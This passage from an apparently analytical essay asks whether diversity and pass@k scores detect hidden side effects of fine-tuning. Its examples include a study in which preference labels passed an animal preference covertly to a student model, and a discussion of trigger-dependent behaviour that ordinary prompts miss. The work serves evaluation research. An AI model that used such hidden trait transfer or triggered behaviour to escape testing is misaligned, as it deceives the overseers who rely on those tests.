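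Han did not measure diversity across repeated answers, and the test with ambiguous questions used a temperature of zero. Such a large change in style might well have affected embedding diversity. That would have given the tester a reason to look at the answers, but no indication that the problem was missing warnings.

Another side effect in the same study was that the model began inserting fragments of Chinese after the safety stage. As a result, the share of responses containing non-Korean script rose from 5% to 21% on prompts unrelated to safety. These fragments could have raised a diversity score that counts different word sequences.

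Pass@k on mathematics is also limited because it tests ability, whereas many side effects concern what a model tends to do. Han's social questions each come in an ambiguous version and a version with enough information to answer. Accuracy on the answerable versions was 88.2% for the base model and 88.6% after the safety stage, while the share of ambiguous versions that the model declined to answer rose from 81% to 93%. This change was an improvement, but a harmful change in behaviour could leave accuracy just as steady.

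### A trait passed through preference labels

A hidden change can also come from training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, continue lists of numbers. They gave a judge, a separate copy of the same model, an instruction saying that it loved a particular animal. For up to five of the student's continuations per prompt, they calculated how much more probable each one was under the judge with this instruction than with a neutral one. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

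The training data did not mention animals. After training, the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal in fifty differently worded multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of questions on which the student assigned the target animal a higher probability than a control model did. A value of 50% means no consistent difference.

| Target animal | Judge's labels | Reversed labels |
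|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

For cats and lions, reversing the labels reversed the effect, so the effect did not come merely from training on lists of numbers. The panda result is weak. The fifty questions are versions of one question, so they aren't fifty independent tests.

Each comparison could convey about 4.3 bits of information from the judge, more than the one bit per label that Magistrali and colleagues emphasize. This is because they also used the judge's scores to choose which two continuations to compare, and there are twenty ways to pick a best and a worst from five.

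The danger is also less clear in more realistic conditions. When a judge biased only by its instruction had to choose directly between two continuations, the effect reversed. For all three animals, the student trained on the judge's labels favoured the target less than the student trained on reversed labels did. A second round of training strengthened the transfer with supervised fine-tuning but weakened it with DPO.

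Magistrali and colleagues measured neither diversity nor pass@k, so it is unknown whether either would have revealed the trait, though there are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a model initially names pandas 40% of the time, lions and cats 20% each, and two other animals 10% each. If training moves 10 points from pandas to lions, the entropy rises slightly, from 2.12 to 2.17 bits. A tester looking for narrowing would have to think to ask about animals, and would then see a small gain in variety.

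A diversity test might even flag the wrong model. The researchers trained the control to prefer the continuations to which the judge assigned the highest probability under neutral instructions. Training a model to prefer probable text is known to be able to make its output less varied. If it did so here, the control would look suspiciously narrow, while the students with the hidden trait would pass the test. Sampling repeated answers from all the models would show whether this happened.

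### Rare and triggered behaviour

Some side effects are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. If a test samples sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 45% chance of never appearing among the 8,000 samples. If it appeared once, it would barely affect the diversity score. That answer would be in 15 of the 120 pairs for its prompt, so even if it were unrelated to the other answers, it could raise the mean cosine distance over all 500 prompts by only about 0.00025.

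The pass@k formula also applies to harmful answers. If q is the probability of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k. But the tester needs some way to recognize harmful answers, which means knowing what to look for.

Drawing more samples doesn't help if the behaviour depends on a trigger that the prompts don't contain. A model might behave normally unless a prompt mentions a certain company or contains a particular phrase. Its distribution of answers to every other prompt could be the same as before, so comparing those answers wouldn't expose the change. In Bajaj's terms, blindness to an unknown trigger is closer to structural for anyone limited to ordinary prompts, whereas blindness to the reversed headache advice is incidental, because comparing answer frequencies would reveal it.

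The only remedy within this approach is to vary the prompts, for instance by topic, language and the kind of user they imply. The preference for lions is a mild example, since a tester who only sampled more lists of numbers would have had little chance of noticing it.

### Testing narrowing as a warning sign

Even if it were measured perfectly, narrowing would be a poor general warning sign if almost every training run produced it. Suppose one run in five has a serious hidden side effect, and narrowing occurs in 90% of those runs and 80% of the harmless ones. Observing narrowing then raises the probability of a side effect only from 20% to 22%. Narrowing well beyond that of a twin could be more informative. If it occurred in half of the runs with a side effect and a tenth of the others, observing it would raise the probability from 20% to 56%.

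These rates are invented for illustration. Estimating the real ones would require many training runs, diversity and pass@k scores for each, and an independent check for side effects. The models from the animal and Korean style experiments would be a sensible place to start, because researchers have already verified that their behaviour changed and trained controls. Someone could sample each model repeatedly and check whether the narrowest models show the largest changes in behaviour.

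The analysis would have to account for other differences between the models. In Han's data, the change in typical answer length correlates at −0.965 with the change in how often the model answered ambiguous questions. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the style models, which wrote short answers, and their twins, which wrote long ones. Within the style group, the correlation was positive. A diversity score could likewise appear to predict side effects only because it separates two kinds of training.

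Longer training on one side of a cultural disagreement both concentrated a model's default answers and made the model harder to steer, so the two effects would increase together over a single run. A fair test would compare models that had the same amount of training and account for the strength of the KL penalty, since Dierking and colleagues found that models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer after the same number of steps.
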